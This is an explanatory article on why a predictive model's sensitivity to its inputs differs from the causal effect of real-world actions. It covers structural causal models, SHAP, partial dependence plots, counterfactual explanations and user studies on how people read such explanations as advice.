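# When a model's sensitivity to its inputs can be used as advice for action

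## What is the difference between changing a prediction and changing an outcome?

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something not yet known from facts already on record. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a patient will develop a blood clot. An algorithm usually derives the rule from past cases by searching for the combination of recorded facts that comes closest to what happened. The recorded facts are the model's features, and the real-world outcome is its target. The prediction is the number the model produces to estimate the target, and is distinct from the target itself.

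Anyone with access to a model can change one input, run the model again and see how far the prediction moves. This is the model's sensitivity to that input, and it takes very little computation. It is easy to confuse with something people care about much more, which is how the outcome would change if the applicant or patient really changed in that respect. The two are sometimes the same, but quite often they differ in size, and in some cases they have opposite signs.

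*Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a published model that estimates which cancer patients will develop a blood clot. From twenty candidate features, its developers' selection procedure kept the site of the tumour and the blood concentration of a protein called D-dimer. D-dimer appears in the blood only after clotting has started, so it is a marker of a clot and not a cause. Measuring it helps predict clots, but a drug that only removed D-dimer would lower the predicted risk of everyone who took it without affecting their clots.

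### A worked example

Three variables are enough to show how this happens. Take a group of students, and measure everything relative to the average student, so that negative values are possible. C is how much a student has studied, Y is how well the student knows the subject, and E is the exam mark. C is a cause feature, meaning a feature that influences the target. E is an effect feature, meaning a feature that the target influences. C follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, variance 1), and the other two arise like this:

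Y = C + U_Y

E = Y + U_E

The two U terms are noise and stand for all other, unrecorded influences on knowledge or marks. Both are standard normal and independent of C and of each other. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equations for a psychiatric patient who asks to spend a day outside the facility. There, C is a general risk score, Y is the risk of self-harm that day, and E is a quick examination of mood.

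The model receives C and E and has to estimate Y. Since C is on record, the only uncertain part of Y is the noise U_Y, and the record holds one clue to it. Subtracting C from E leaves E − C = U_Y + U_E, a sum of two noises of equal size. Nothing in the record separates their shares, so the best guess gives each of them half, which puts U_Y at (E − C)/2. Adding C back gives

best prediction = C + (E − C)/2 = (C + E)/2.

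No other rule has a smaller average squared error, and any competent learning algorithm with enough data would end up close to this one.

Now suppose a clerk adds 2 to a student's exam mark. The student's knowledge does not change, because E does not appear in the equation that produces Y. The prediction still rises by 1, so sensitivity overstates the effect of changing the mark.

If the student instead studies more and raises C by 2, knowledge also rises by 2. But adding 2 to C in the model while leaving E unchanged raises the prediction by only 1, half of the true effect. The edited record describes a student who studied much more but got the same mark. Past students who fitted that description tended to know less than their studying would suggest, so the fitted rule gives a lower prediction for such records. When a real student studies more, the next exam mark rises by 2 along with knowledge,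 and the prediction from the new record rises by the full 2.

A small change to the example reverses the sign of the model's sensitivity to studying. If the examiner also gives marks for coursework, studying raises the mark directly as well as through knowledge: E = Y + 2C + U_E. By the same reasoning, the best prediction is now (E − C)/2. Adding 2 to C in the model while holding E fixed lowers the prediction by 1, but studying that much more still raises knowledge by 2. The model is as accurate as before, yet an adviser who treated its sensitivities as the effects of studying would tell students to study less.

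### A true fact about the wrong thing

The equations for C, Y and E form a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable specifying how that variable arises from its direct causes and from unobserved noise. In each equation, the terms on the right determine the variable on the left. Rearranging E = Y + U_E into Y = E − U_E is valid algebra, but the new equation gets the causal direction wrong, because marks do not produce knowledge.

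An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a value, written do(E = 3) for setting E to 3. In the model, this means replacing the equation for E with the constant 3 and leaving every other equation unchanged. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between seeing a value and setting it with two dice, of which an observer learns only the sum and the difference. If the observer sees that the sum is 2, the difference must be 0, because both dice show a one. If the observer instead sets the sum to 2 by misreporting it, the probability that the difference is 0 is still 1/6.

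*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) includes the prediction in the causal model as a separate variable, with the classifier as its structural equation. Editing an input is then a valid intervention, but it is an intervention on a computer program. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates an object's true features from the values plugged into the algorithm. The plugged-in values cause the output however the true features are causally related, so their effect can be measured without knowing those relations.

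Editing an input to a model shows how that input causally affects the model's prediction. It is a mistake to treat this effect as the effect on the outcome being predicted. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that predicts from symptoms whether a visitor has Covid. Taking cough drops may change the visitor's predicted diagnosis without changing whether they are infected.

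A good model's predictions track the outcome in cases like those it learned from, where nobody tampered with exam marks, so it is easy to mistake a change in the prediction for a change in the outcome. If a clerk adds 2 to every mark, the predictions become too high by 1 on average, but they stay accurate if every student studies more and retakes the exam. Accuracy on past records can't be used to tell which actions will keep the predictions accurate.

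### Hidden common causes

A feature can also predict the target when neither influences the other. Let H be a household's wealth, X the size of its garden and Y its reliability in repaying loans, all on standardised scales, with

X = H + U_X

Y = H + U_Y

and with H and both noises standard normal and independent. The lender records X but not H. The best prediction of Y from X is then a straight line through zero whose slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, since H is all they share. The variance of X is 2. The slope is therefore 1/2, and adding 2 to the garden in the model raises the predicted reliability by 1. The effect of an actual extension of the garden is 0.

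H is a confounder, a variable that influences both the target and a feature or action, so that the two correlate without either causing the other. If the lender also recorded H, the best prediction would be H and the coefficient on X would drop to zero.

Records of X and Y alone cannot show whether extending a garden would raise Y. Imagine a second world in which gardens do help, perhaps because people sell the vegetables. X has variance 2, and Y = X/2 + noise, where the noise has variance 3/2. As in the first world, X and Y each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Since everything is normal, those numbers fix the whole distribution, so the two worlds generate statistically identical records, and collecting more of them would not help anyone tell which world they live in. Yet extending the garden by 2 raises Y by 1 in the second world and has no effect on Y in the first.

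### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association concerns what one variable indicates about another when we only observe them. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Bareinboim and colleagues work through an example with an invented population, in which questions at the three levels have very different answers.

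In one example population, a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant people develop hypertension as a symptom, and doctors mostly give a certain drug to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Taking the drug is associated with higher survival, with 74% of those who take it surviving compared with 32% of those who don't, because most of the people who take it are resistant. But an intervention that gave everyone the drug would lower survival, since 25% of the population would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did. The counterfactual result is different again, as about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it.

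Reversals of this kind occur in real medical data. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that models of cardiovascular risk commonly give blood-pressure drugs a coefficient in the opposite direction to their causal effect. Patients already on the drugs at a first assessment tend to differ from other patients in ways that aren't recorded, and the coefficient also reflects those differences.

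Bareinboim and colleagues also prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, by which data from one level leave questions at the higher levels open for almost every structural causal model. The garden is one example. Estimating effects from records therefore requires assumptions about what causes what, and the estimates are only as good as those assumptions. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the effect of every feature from a new table alone, using simulated tables for which they knew the true effects. On new simulations from a linear family, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects. When the linear simulations included hidden confounders, the correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that simply used correlations. According to their analysis, when several causal models fit a table equally well, the ideal estimate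 is an average of the effects in those models, weighted by how common each model was in training. For the garden, that average could easily fall between the effects in the two worlds and be correct in neither.

### The counterfactual for one person

Advice is usually for a particular person, so the third level matters in practice. A structural causal model yields a causal counterfactual in three steps. For example, we can ask what would have happened to a student with C = 0, Y = 1 and E = 3 had the student studied more, with C = 2.

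1. Infer the noise. Knowledge was 1 with no extra studying, so U_Y = 1. The mark was 3 with knowledge at 1, so U_E = 2.
2. Apply the action. Replace the equation for C with C = 2.
3. Compute the result with the same noise. Y = 2 + 1 = 3, and E = 3 + 2 = 5.

This student would have reached a knowledge of 3. The average student would reach 2 if made to study that much. Editing C in the predictive model gives (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. This is an associational counterfactual, the prediction one gets by editing inputs and running the model again. "Counterfactual explanations" are normally of this kind. In ordinary English, the three numbers sound like answers to the same question.

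Inferring the noise ties the answer to the individual. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which discusses AI systems that simulate their surroundings, describes simulations that skip this step as "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

When the advice comes in advance, Y is still unknown, so the noise can only be estimated. For the same student without the Y on record, the best guess for U_Y is (3 − 0)/2 = 1.5, and the expected result of studying more is 3.5. The ordinary prediction was 1.5, so the expected gain is 2, as it should be. The calculation also assumes that the noise stays the same. That is reasonable for a student's aptitude but much less so for the psychiatric patient, whose risk on a given day may depend on the weather. If fresh noise replaces the old, past luck carries no information about the next attempt, and the expected result of C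 = 2 is 2.

### When a coefficient is an effect

In some models, the sensitivity to an input equals the effect of changing that input. In a linear model, the coefficient on a feature equals the total effect of changing that feature if the other inputs block every confounding path between the feature and the target, and none of those inputs is affected by the change. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, restates this as Pearl's back-door criterion.

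The back-door criterion uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. A back-door path connects the feature X to the target Y and starts with an arrow pointing into X, as in X ← H → Y. Including H as an input blocks this path. A collider is a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. It blocks the path when left out, but including it, or anything it influences, opens the path. Including every available variable therefore doesn't guarantee that all back-door paths are blocked.

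| Feature raised by 2 | Other input | Change in prediction after the edit | Change in target after the action | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | E | +1 | +2 | No, E lies downstream of C |
| C | none | +2 | +2 | Yes |
| E | C | +1 | 0 | No, Y itself produces E |
| X | none | +1 | 0 | No, the path through H is open |
| X | H | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Dropping E corrects the coefficient on C but doubles the average squared error of the predictions, from 1/2 to 1, so a developer who wants accuracy is right to keep E. No choice of inputs can correct the coefficient on E, because there is no variable between Y and E to include.

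The rule against downstream inputs also applies to the steps through which an action works. Suppose studying improves knowledge only through the practice problems a student solves. If the model has both studying and problems solved as inputs, the coefficient on studying is zero. That correctly describes the effect of studying apart from the practice problems, but it is badly misleading as advice on whether the student should study. Flaxman and colleagues include this pattern among their small test models as an example of a feature that is causal but not predictive by the usual measures of importance.

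A single model rarely meets the condition for all its features at once. Arnold and colleagues ask how much chemotherapy raises the risk of a clot. In their diagram, the model should include age, sex, tumour site and tumour size, which confound the relationship, and leave out platelet count, through which chemotherapy acts. But doctors consider tumour size when they decide on chemotherapy, so the same model's coefficient on tumour size misses any effect that tumour size has through treatment. Epidemiologists call reading every coefficient as a total effect the "Table 2 fallacy", a term that *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces to a 2013 article by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland. In a simulation in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020), the model correctly estimated the effect of its main variable, but the coefficient on the control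 variable matched no causal effect. Adding one more variable moved the control's coefficient to −0.016, compared with a true effect of zero.

Most current models are not linear and have no single coefficient, but the same requirement applies. One common tool, the partial dependence plot, shows the average prediction as one input varies. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the plot shows an average causal effect if the model performs well and the remaining inputs are a valid adjustment set, meaning that they deal with confounding as described above. One can test the model's performance on held-out records, but whether the adjustment set is valid depends on the diagram, which someone who knows the subject has to draw and defend.

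## What do explanation tools say about a model, and what do they leave out?

Explanation tools describe how a model's prediction depends on its inputs. Even a small neural network can have about a thousand learned weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why one applicant got a low score. The tools are easy to try on the student example, where the model is just (C + E)/2, with C for studying and E for the exam mark. Raising C by 1 raises knowledge by 1, and raising E does not change knowledge.

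### Gradients and partial dependence plots

The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the student model it is 1/2 for both inputs. In a neural network it varies from case to case, and it can mislead about larger changes. If a credit score only matters above some threshold, the gradient is zero for an applicant well below it, even though a large enough increase in the score could change the prediction.

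A partial dependence plot covers the whole range of a feature. To draw it, an analyst sets the feature to some value v in every record, leaves the rest of each record alone, runs the model on all the edited records and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other values of v. With X_rest standing for the other features,

PD(v) = average of f(v, X_rest) over all records.

For the students this is a straight line with a slope of 1/2, whichever input is on the axis. The average can hide differences between individual cases. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) drew separate lines for individual cars in a model of fuel economy. As acceleration time went from 15 to 20 seconds, the predicted mileage fell for some cars and rose for others.

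The plot also leaves out any effect the change would have on the other inputs, because it holds them at their recorded values. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that a partial dependence plot shows a "natural direct effect" on the prediction, the part of the effect that does not pass through other features. It also defines a total dependence plot, in which the other features respond as a causal model specifies. In the total plot, the line for studying has a slope of 1 because the exam mark rises too, and this slope happens to match the true effect of studying on knowledge. The slope for the exam mark is still 1/2, because even the total plot shows effects on the prediction, not on knowledge.

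### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, explains a single prediction by giving each feature a score. It adapts a formula from 1953, by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, for dividing a team's winnings among its members. One starts from the average prediction, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and notes how much the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so a feature's score is its average step over all possible orders:

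φ_i = (1/M!) × sum over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)].

M is the number of features, S is the set revealed before feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this input and its average prediction.

To compute v(S), the analyst needs values for the hidden features. The conditional version draws them from cases that share the revealed values, while the "interventional" version draws them from all cases.

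The student with C = 0 and E = 3 has a prediction of 1.5, against an average of 0. The interventional scores are 0 for studying and 1.5 for the mark, since in a linear model each score is the coefficient times the input's distance from its average. The conditional scores are −0.25 and 1.75. Studying gets a negative score because a student with a mark of 3 probably studied more than average. If the mark is known first, learning that C = 0 lowers the expected prediction from 2 to 1.5, a change of −0.5. If C = 0 is learned first, the expected prediction doesn't change. The conditional score for studying is the average of these two changes, −0.25. Neither the interventional nor the conditional score gives the student's expected gain from studying more.

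Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version with a model that outputs its first feature. If a second, unused feature always equals the first, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the conditional version gives the unused feature a score of 1/4 whenever both equal 1, while the interventional version gives it 0. "Interventional SHAP" changes only the numbers fed into the program, so it does not estimate what any action would do in the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends this version for debugging, and also for causal reasoning if the features can be changed independently, which is not true of studying and exam marks.

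Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the task. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set up to ten of them to the average value, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. In a second test, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores identified more of the 40 because they spread credit over correlated genes that the model had dropped. Only the loan test resembles advice, and it measured success by the model's own prediction, so it gives no evidence that any applicant would have become more likely to repay.

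*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also notes a practical drawback of each version. The conditional version needs a further model of how the features relate to each other, while the interventional version runs the model on combinations of features unlike its training data. Neither version solves the causal problem. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a feature C has no influence on the target Y, but both influence a third feature, G. Ordinary Shapley values give C a negative score because, at a given level of G, a high C accounts for more of G and so suggests a lower Y. The score correctly reflects how C helps predict Y, but lowering C would not raise Y.

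### The nearest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed skipping the inner workings of the model and telling people what would have changed the decision. Their example is a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and explains that it would have made an offer at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of this kind with the smallest possible change. To find one, a computer searches for an edited record x′ that minimises

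λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the person's actual record and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises an output that misses y′, and the second penalises distance from the actual record. The program repeats the search with larger and larger λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k.

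MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count for less in features that vary a lot. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours solutions that change only one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose an advanced course admits students whose predicted knowledge is at least 2. A student with C = 0 and E = 3 has a prediction of 1.5, and adding 1 to either input would be enough to get in. Marks vary more than studying does, so a one-point change in the mark counts as smaller, and the nearest counterfactual is that the student would have been admitted with a mark of 4. This is true of the admission rule, but having the exam regraded to a 4 would not teach the student anything.

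Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out of their counterfactual explanations, because building an accurate one and explaining it to lay people is very hard. Their definition holds all other variables constant. They compare a counterfactual explanation to a statement of what someone's belief depends on, which can be accurate even if the belief is silly, such as trusting a person for being a Capricorn. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result from the current model. The third aim is acceptance, which need not involve improvement. In one of their examples, a woman learns what her diabetes risk score would be at a different insulin level. They suggest that a doctor choosing a treatment might want counterfactuals from a causal model instead.

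### Scores that do no better than guessing

So far the tools have described the student model accurately, and problems came only from applying the description to students. With more flexible models, SHAP can describe even the model inaccurately. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The interventional version of SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline case to the case being explained.

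The theorems cover two practical questions. The recourse test is whether raising a feature would increase the model's output more than lowering it would, within some distance of the present case. The spurious-feature test is whether the output responds at all to small changes in a feature that should be irrelevant, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over models, any rule for answering these questions from the scores does no better than a coin toss, because it detects the behaviour in question no more often than it raises false alarms.

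A model whose only feature is income shows why. If the model predicts 0.6 for an applicant and 0.5 on average, completeness forces income's score to be 0.1. The score is the same whether the model's curve rises or falls at the applicant's income, as long as the curve bends elsewhere to keep the average at 0.5. Linearity extends this construction to many features. If a class of models is flexible enough to bend this way, as neural networks of moderate size are, it contains a model for every combination of score and behaviour near the applicant.

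Experiments suggest that trained networks often resemble the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved single features by up to a tenth of their range, and compared the change in output with each method's scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two similar local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method worked well on images. Chen and colleagues' success with LendingClub is compatible with these results because they used a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds of default. In a linear model, an interventional score measures exactly the effect of moving a feature to its average.

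Explanation tools can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored components of a neural network's internal activity, then intervened on them and measured the effects. In one set of tests, the scores from three methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but all three corresponded poorly to the measured effects.

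This problem concerns the model's own behaviour and arises before any causal question about the world. The straightforward remedy is to run the model on many edited inputs. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds 1 and the aim is to detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change of input. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random tries give a better than 90% chance of success for one feature, but ten features together need about 20,000 tries for the same chance.

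### A subscription model with known causes

Even an accurate description of a model can be bad advice. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every variable. They trained a standard model on eight features and plotted its SHAP values against the true effects. The model had no data on how much each customer needed the product or how many bugs the customer ran into.

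| Feature | Relation to renewal in the SHAP plot | True effect | Source of the error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Hidden need for the product | Experiment |
| Discount | Negative | Small, positive | Hidden need for the product | Experiment |
| Ad spending | Positive | None | Usage and recent upgrades drive it | Double machine learning |
| Sales calls | Positive, too small | Positive | Other features carry the effect | Drop downstream features |
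| Economy | Positive | Positive | No error | None needed |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they find and report more bugs, and they also renew. The sales force gives the biggest discounts to customers who seem least interested, and those customers often leave anyway. Any manager would see that adding bugs is not a way to increase renewals. The ad spending result is more dangerous because it sounds sensible, and a company could easily act on it and discover the mistake only after spending the money.

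Ad spending is repairable because its causes are on record. Double machine learning, the method Dillon and colleagues use, has three steps:

1. Predict ad spending from the other features.
2. Predict renewal from the same features.
3. Check whether the unpredicted part of ad spending goes along with the unpredicted part of renewal.

The method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, it wrongly estimated a large negative effect because no recorded feature captures how much the customer needs the product. Assigning discounts at random would show their true effect. Partial sources of randomness, such as a reminder email that nudges some customers and not others, can sometimes substitute for a full experiment.

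Sales calls need the opposite treatment. Each call adds an interaction with the customer, and in the simulation's code an interaction has three times the direct weight of the call itself. With both features in the model, interactions get most of the credit. Dillon and colleagues recommend removing that feature, but calls also increase the customer's need for the product, which affects usage, discounts and bug reports, so removing interactions alone would still leave out part of the calls' effect. Their corrected model uses sales calls as its only feature, which works because the simulation assigns calls at random.

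When the diagram is uncertain, they consider it generally safer to control for a feature than to leave it out, because controlling for a feature unnecessarily tends to hide real effects, while leaving out a necessary control tends to produce false ones. Colliders, like G in the *cc-Shapley* example, are an exception.

### Where a true account of the model is enough

Sometimes people want to know about the model itself. If a bank has recorded an applicant's income wrongly, correcting the record changes only that input, so rerunning the model with the right figure shows exactly what the decision would have been. Wachter and colleagues give such checks as one reason for treating the features as independent.

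Auditors can use explanation tools to find out what a model relies on. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For Black students with low predictions, the nearest counterfactual included being white, which proves that the network's output depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Conditional Shapley values can help detect indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, but the index still received a substantial score because it correlates with features such as waist size. The same method could reveal that a lender's model relies on stand-ins for an attribute it officially excludes.

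An accurate explanation of a model can also expose a dangerous fault. Zhao and Hastie recount how, in 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia deaths had learned to rate patients with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals were sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the better care lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. The researchers could recognise the problem because they could read the rule the model had learned.

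### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for partial dependence is the same as Pearl's formula for estimating an effect from records:

expected Y under do(X = v) = average over records of the expected Y given X = v and X_rest.

If the model f accurately estimates the expected target for each combination of features, the right-hand side is PD(v). The two sides are equal if the other features meet the back-door criterion. Zhao and Hastie therefore ask for an accurate predictive model, enough knowledge of the subject to defend a causal diagram, and a suitable plot.

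Zhao and Hastie apply this to house prices in 506 areas around Boston to see what people pay for clean air. Pollution plausibly results from the other recorded features, such as industry and distance from highways, and doesn't cause them. If those features also block all confounding, the plots show the effect of pollution on prices. Prices hardly changed until pollution reached a fairly high level, and then they dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding.

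In Zhao and Hastie's data on cars, a car's region of origin influences its engine size, weight and other features, so a plot for origin shows only the direct part of its effect. Japanese cars had much better mileage in the raw data than American ones, whose engines were more than twice as large on average. The gap was far smaller in the plots, which hold engine size fixed. Acceleration is a result of the other features, so its plot could in principle show its full effect. But that effect was small, and its estimated direction differed among the three algorithms they tried. Zhao and Hastie advise treating such plots as a source of hypotheses for experiments or carefully designed studies.

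*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a feature has a non-zero average sensitivity exactly when it is a direct cause of the target, provided that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, there are no hidden variables, and no feature is downstream of the target. The result also relies on a standard assumption linking the data to the causal diagram. It identifies direct causes but doesn't measure total effects. For this weaker conclusion, the user needs to know only which features come before the target, not how they affect each other.

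When a cause is hidden, Cheng and colleagues accept one of its observable effects as a suitable substitute. That is reasonable for an expert judging whether a model has picked up on the right things. But in the subscription example, bug reports are such a substitute for the customer's need for the product, and getting customers to file more of them would not make anyone renew.

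## Do people read an explanation of a decision as advice?

A rejected applicant who reads a counterfactual explanation can take it as a fact about the bank's rule or as advice on what to do next. It is easy to take it as advice because people often say "if X had happened, Y would have happened" when they mean that X causes Y. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes earlier research about a runner who takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and then loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know that the runner could have taken one without side effects.

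### Advice for a friend

Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to imagine that a friend, Tom, wanted a higher salary and had come to them for advice. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group (30 people) heard nothing about AI. The prediction group (31) learned that an AI system had used Tom's details to predict a salary below £30,000. The explanation group (32) learned this and also read a counterfactual explanation for every factor under discussion. One was that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

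Participants rated nine factors. An advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors plausibly influence pay, while expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse are more likely to result from it. An office plant and a smartwatch have no obvious connection with pay. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend it to Tom in the hope of a higher salary. It was a good idea to ask about prediction and action separately, because living in a penthouse is a strong sign of a high salary, but moving into one wouldn't raise Tom's.

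People in the prediction group thought the factors were better predictors of salary than the control group did (p = 0.03, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of a difference), but they were not detectably more willing to recommend acting on those factors (p = 0.74). Counterfactual explanations made people more willing to recommend action than the prediction alone did (p < 0.001), but did not detectably change beliefs about how well the factors predict salary (p = 0.36).

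Because a correlation is some evidence of a cause, learning that office plants matter to the prediction might reasonably make someone a little more open to buying one, but only if it first makes them more confident that plants go along with high salaries. The explanation group showed no clear sign of this added confidence. With about 30 people per group, Tešić and Hahn could have missed a small change, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with about 45 people per group.

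The effect was small overall, and group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Recommendations for the degree and the sector did not differ detectably between groups, perhaps because they were already high and the scale stopped at 100. The increase came instead from the other seven factors, most of which would not raise Tom's salary.

### A warning about correlation

The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first and added a warning for half of the groups. In the explanation group, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor can correlate with higher salary without causing it, and that the explanations describe those correlations too. Participants saw the warning on a separate page and again before answering the questions.

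The warning made people who had read counterfactual explanations less willing to recommend action (p = 0.01). Their recommendations fell to about the level of the groups that had seen only the prediction. The warning probably had an effect, but the p value doesn't measure how large it was, and Tešić and Hahn do not report an effect size.

That level was still too high. In the comparisons in Tešić and Hahn's appendix, people who read both the explanations and the warning remained more willing to recommend action than people who had heard nothing about AI (p < 0.001, or p = 0.002 if the control group had also read a general warning about correlation). In this experiment the prediction alone also raised recommendations, and the warning did not detectably reduce that increase. So the warning offset the additional effect of the explanations, but people still took an AI system's use of a factor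 as some evidence that the factor was a cause. The effect of the prediction alone did not appear in the first experiment, so the evidence for it is weaker.

A general warning also doesn't identify which factors are causes. Ideally, it would make people less keen on the penthouse without changing their view of the degree. In the experiment, ratings appeared to fall for almost every factor, which suggests that people discounted everything they had read. This is better than believing all of it, but it doesn't help Tom decide what to do.

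Both experiments used an invented friend and an invented AI system, and participants rated advice without giving any to a real person or facing consequences for mistakes. They also saw the warning moments before answering, whereas a bank customer might see it once, in small print. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have a larger effect in unfamiliar subjects, where people have weaker beliefs. Most people know that office plants do not raise salaries, but far fewer know whether lowering a particular blood marker prevents a disease. However, each explanation in the study changed only one factor, and longer explanations might persuade people less.

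### When people follow an explanation too closely

A suggestion that works can still be wrong for a particular person. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked online participants to play career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a course in a skill would add one star. The counsellor read feedback on the rejection and chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. The aim was to get the student accepted on the next try, and quickly, because the students were short of money and at risk of eviction. Counsellors earned a bonus only for successful plans, and faster plans paid more.

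In the main experiment, the feedback was either a counterfactual, which gave a set of star ratings that would have led to acceptance, or "reason codes", which listed the three most important skills in order. With some timetables, a counsellor who followed the feedback directly would have the student ready in two semesters, but with others this took three, even though a successful two-semester plan existed. The model that made the decisions had no data on timetables or rent.

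Counsellors' plans got students accepted 78.5% of the time with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, a difference that could easily be chance. When the timetable was awkward, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. Most counsellors who saw a counterfactual followed it closely, even when this meant waiting for a course in the last semester.

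Each star added 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2 to a student's score in the model, depending on the skill. A course in the top skill therefore added as much as a course in the second skill and one in the third combined, so a student with credits to spare could replace a late course with two earlier ones. A counsellor can guess that such trades exist from a ranking of the skills, but not from a single set of target ratings.

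In separate experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues then compared reason codes with two richer kinds of feedback, a bar chart of each skill's importance and a pair of counterfactuals. Each experiment's analysis included about 100 people.

| Alternative to reason codes | Accepted (alternative vs reason codes) | Semesters, easy timetable | Semesters, awkward timetable | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
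| One counterfactual | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 2.00 vs 2.08 | 2.90 vs 2.47 | 74% |
| Importance bars | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 2.09 vs 2.06 | 2.62 vs 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% vs 72.3% | 2.00 vs 2.01 | 2.95 vs 2.36 | 75% |

Two counterfactuals clearly raised the acceptance rate. They also helped when only one of them fitted into two semesters, because counsellors tended to pick the faster one. When both took three semesters, counsellors mostly followed one of them anyway, and some felt they had no choice. About three quarters of participants preferred each alternative to reason codes. This included the bar chart, which brought no measurable benefit, so people's preferences are evidently a poor guide to which explanation helps them.

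In this study, success meant acceptance by a simple model on artificial data, and courses always had their intended effect. The study therefore can't show whether explanations mislead people about causes, but it does show that a counterfactual can lead to a worse plan even when every causal assumption behind it holds. The participants were also not facing rejection themselves. People who were would know their own circumstances better and have more reason to look for alternatives.

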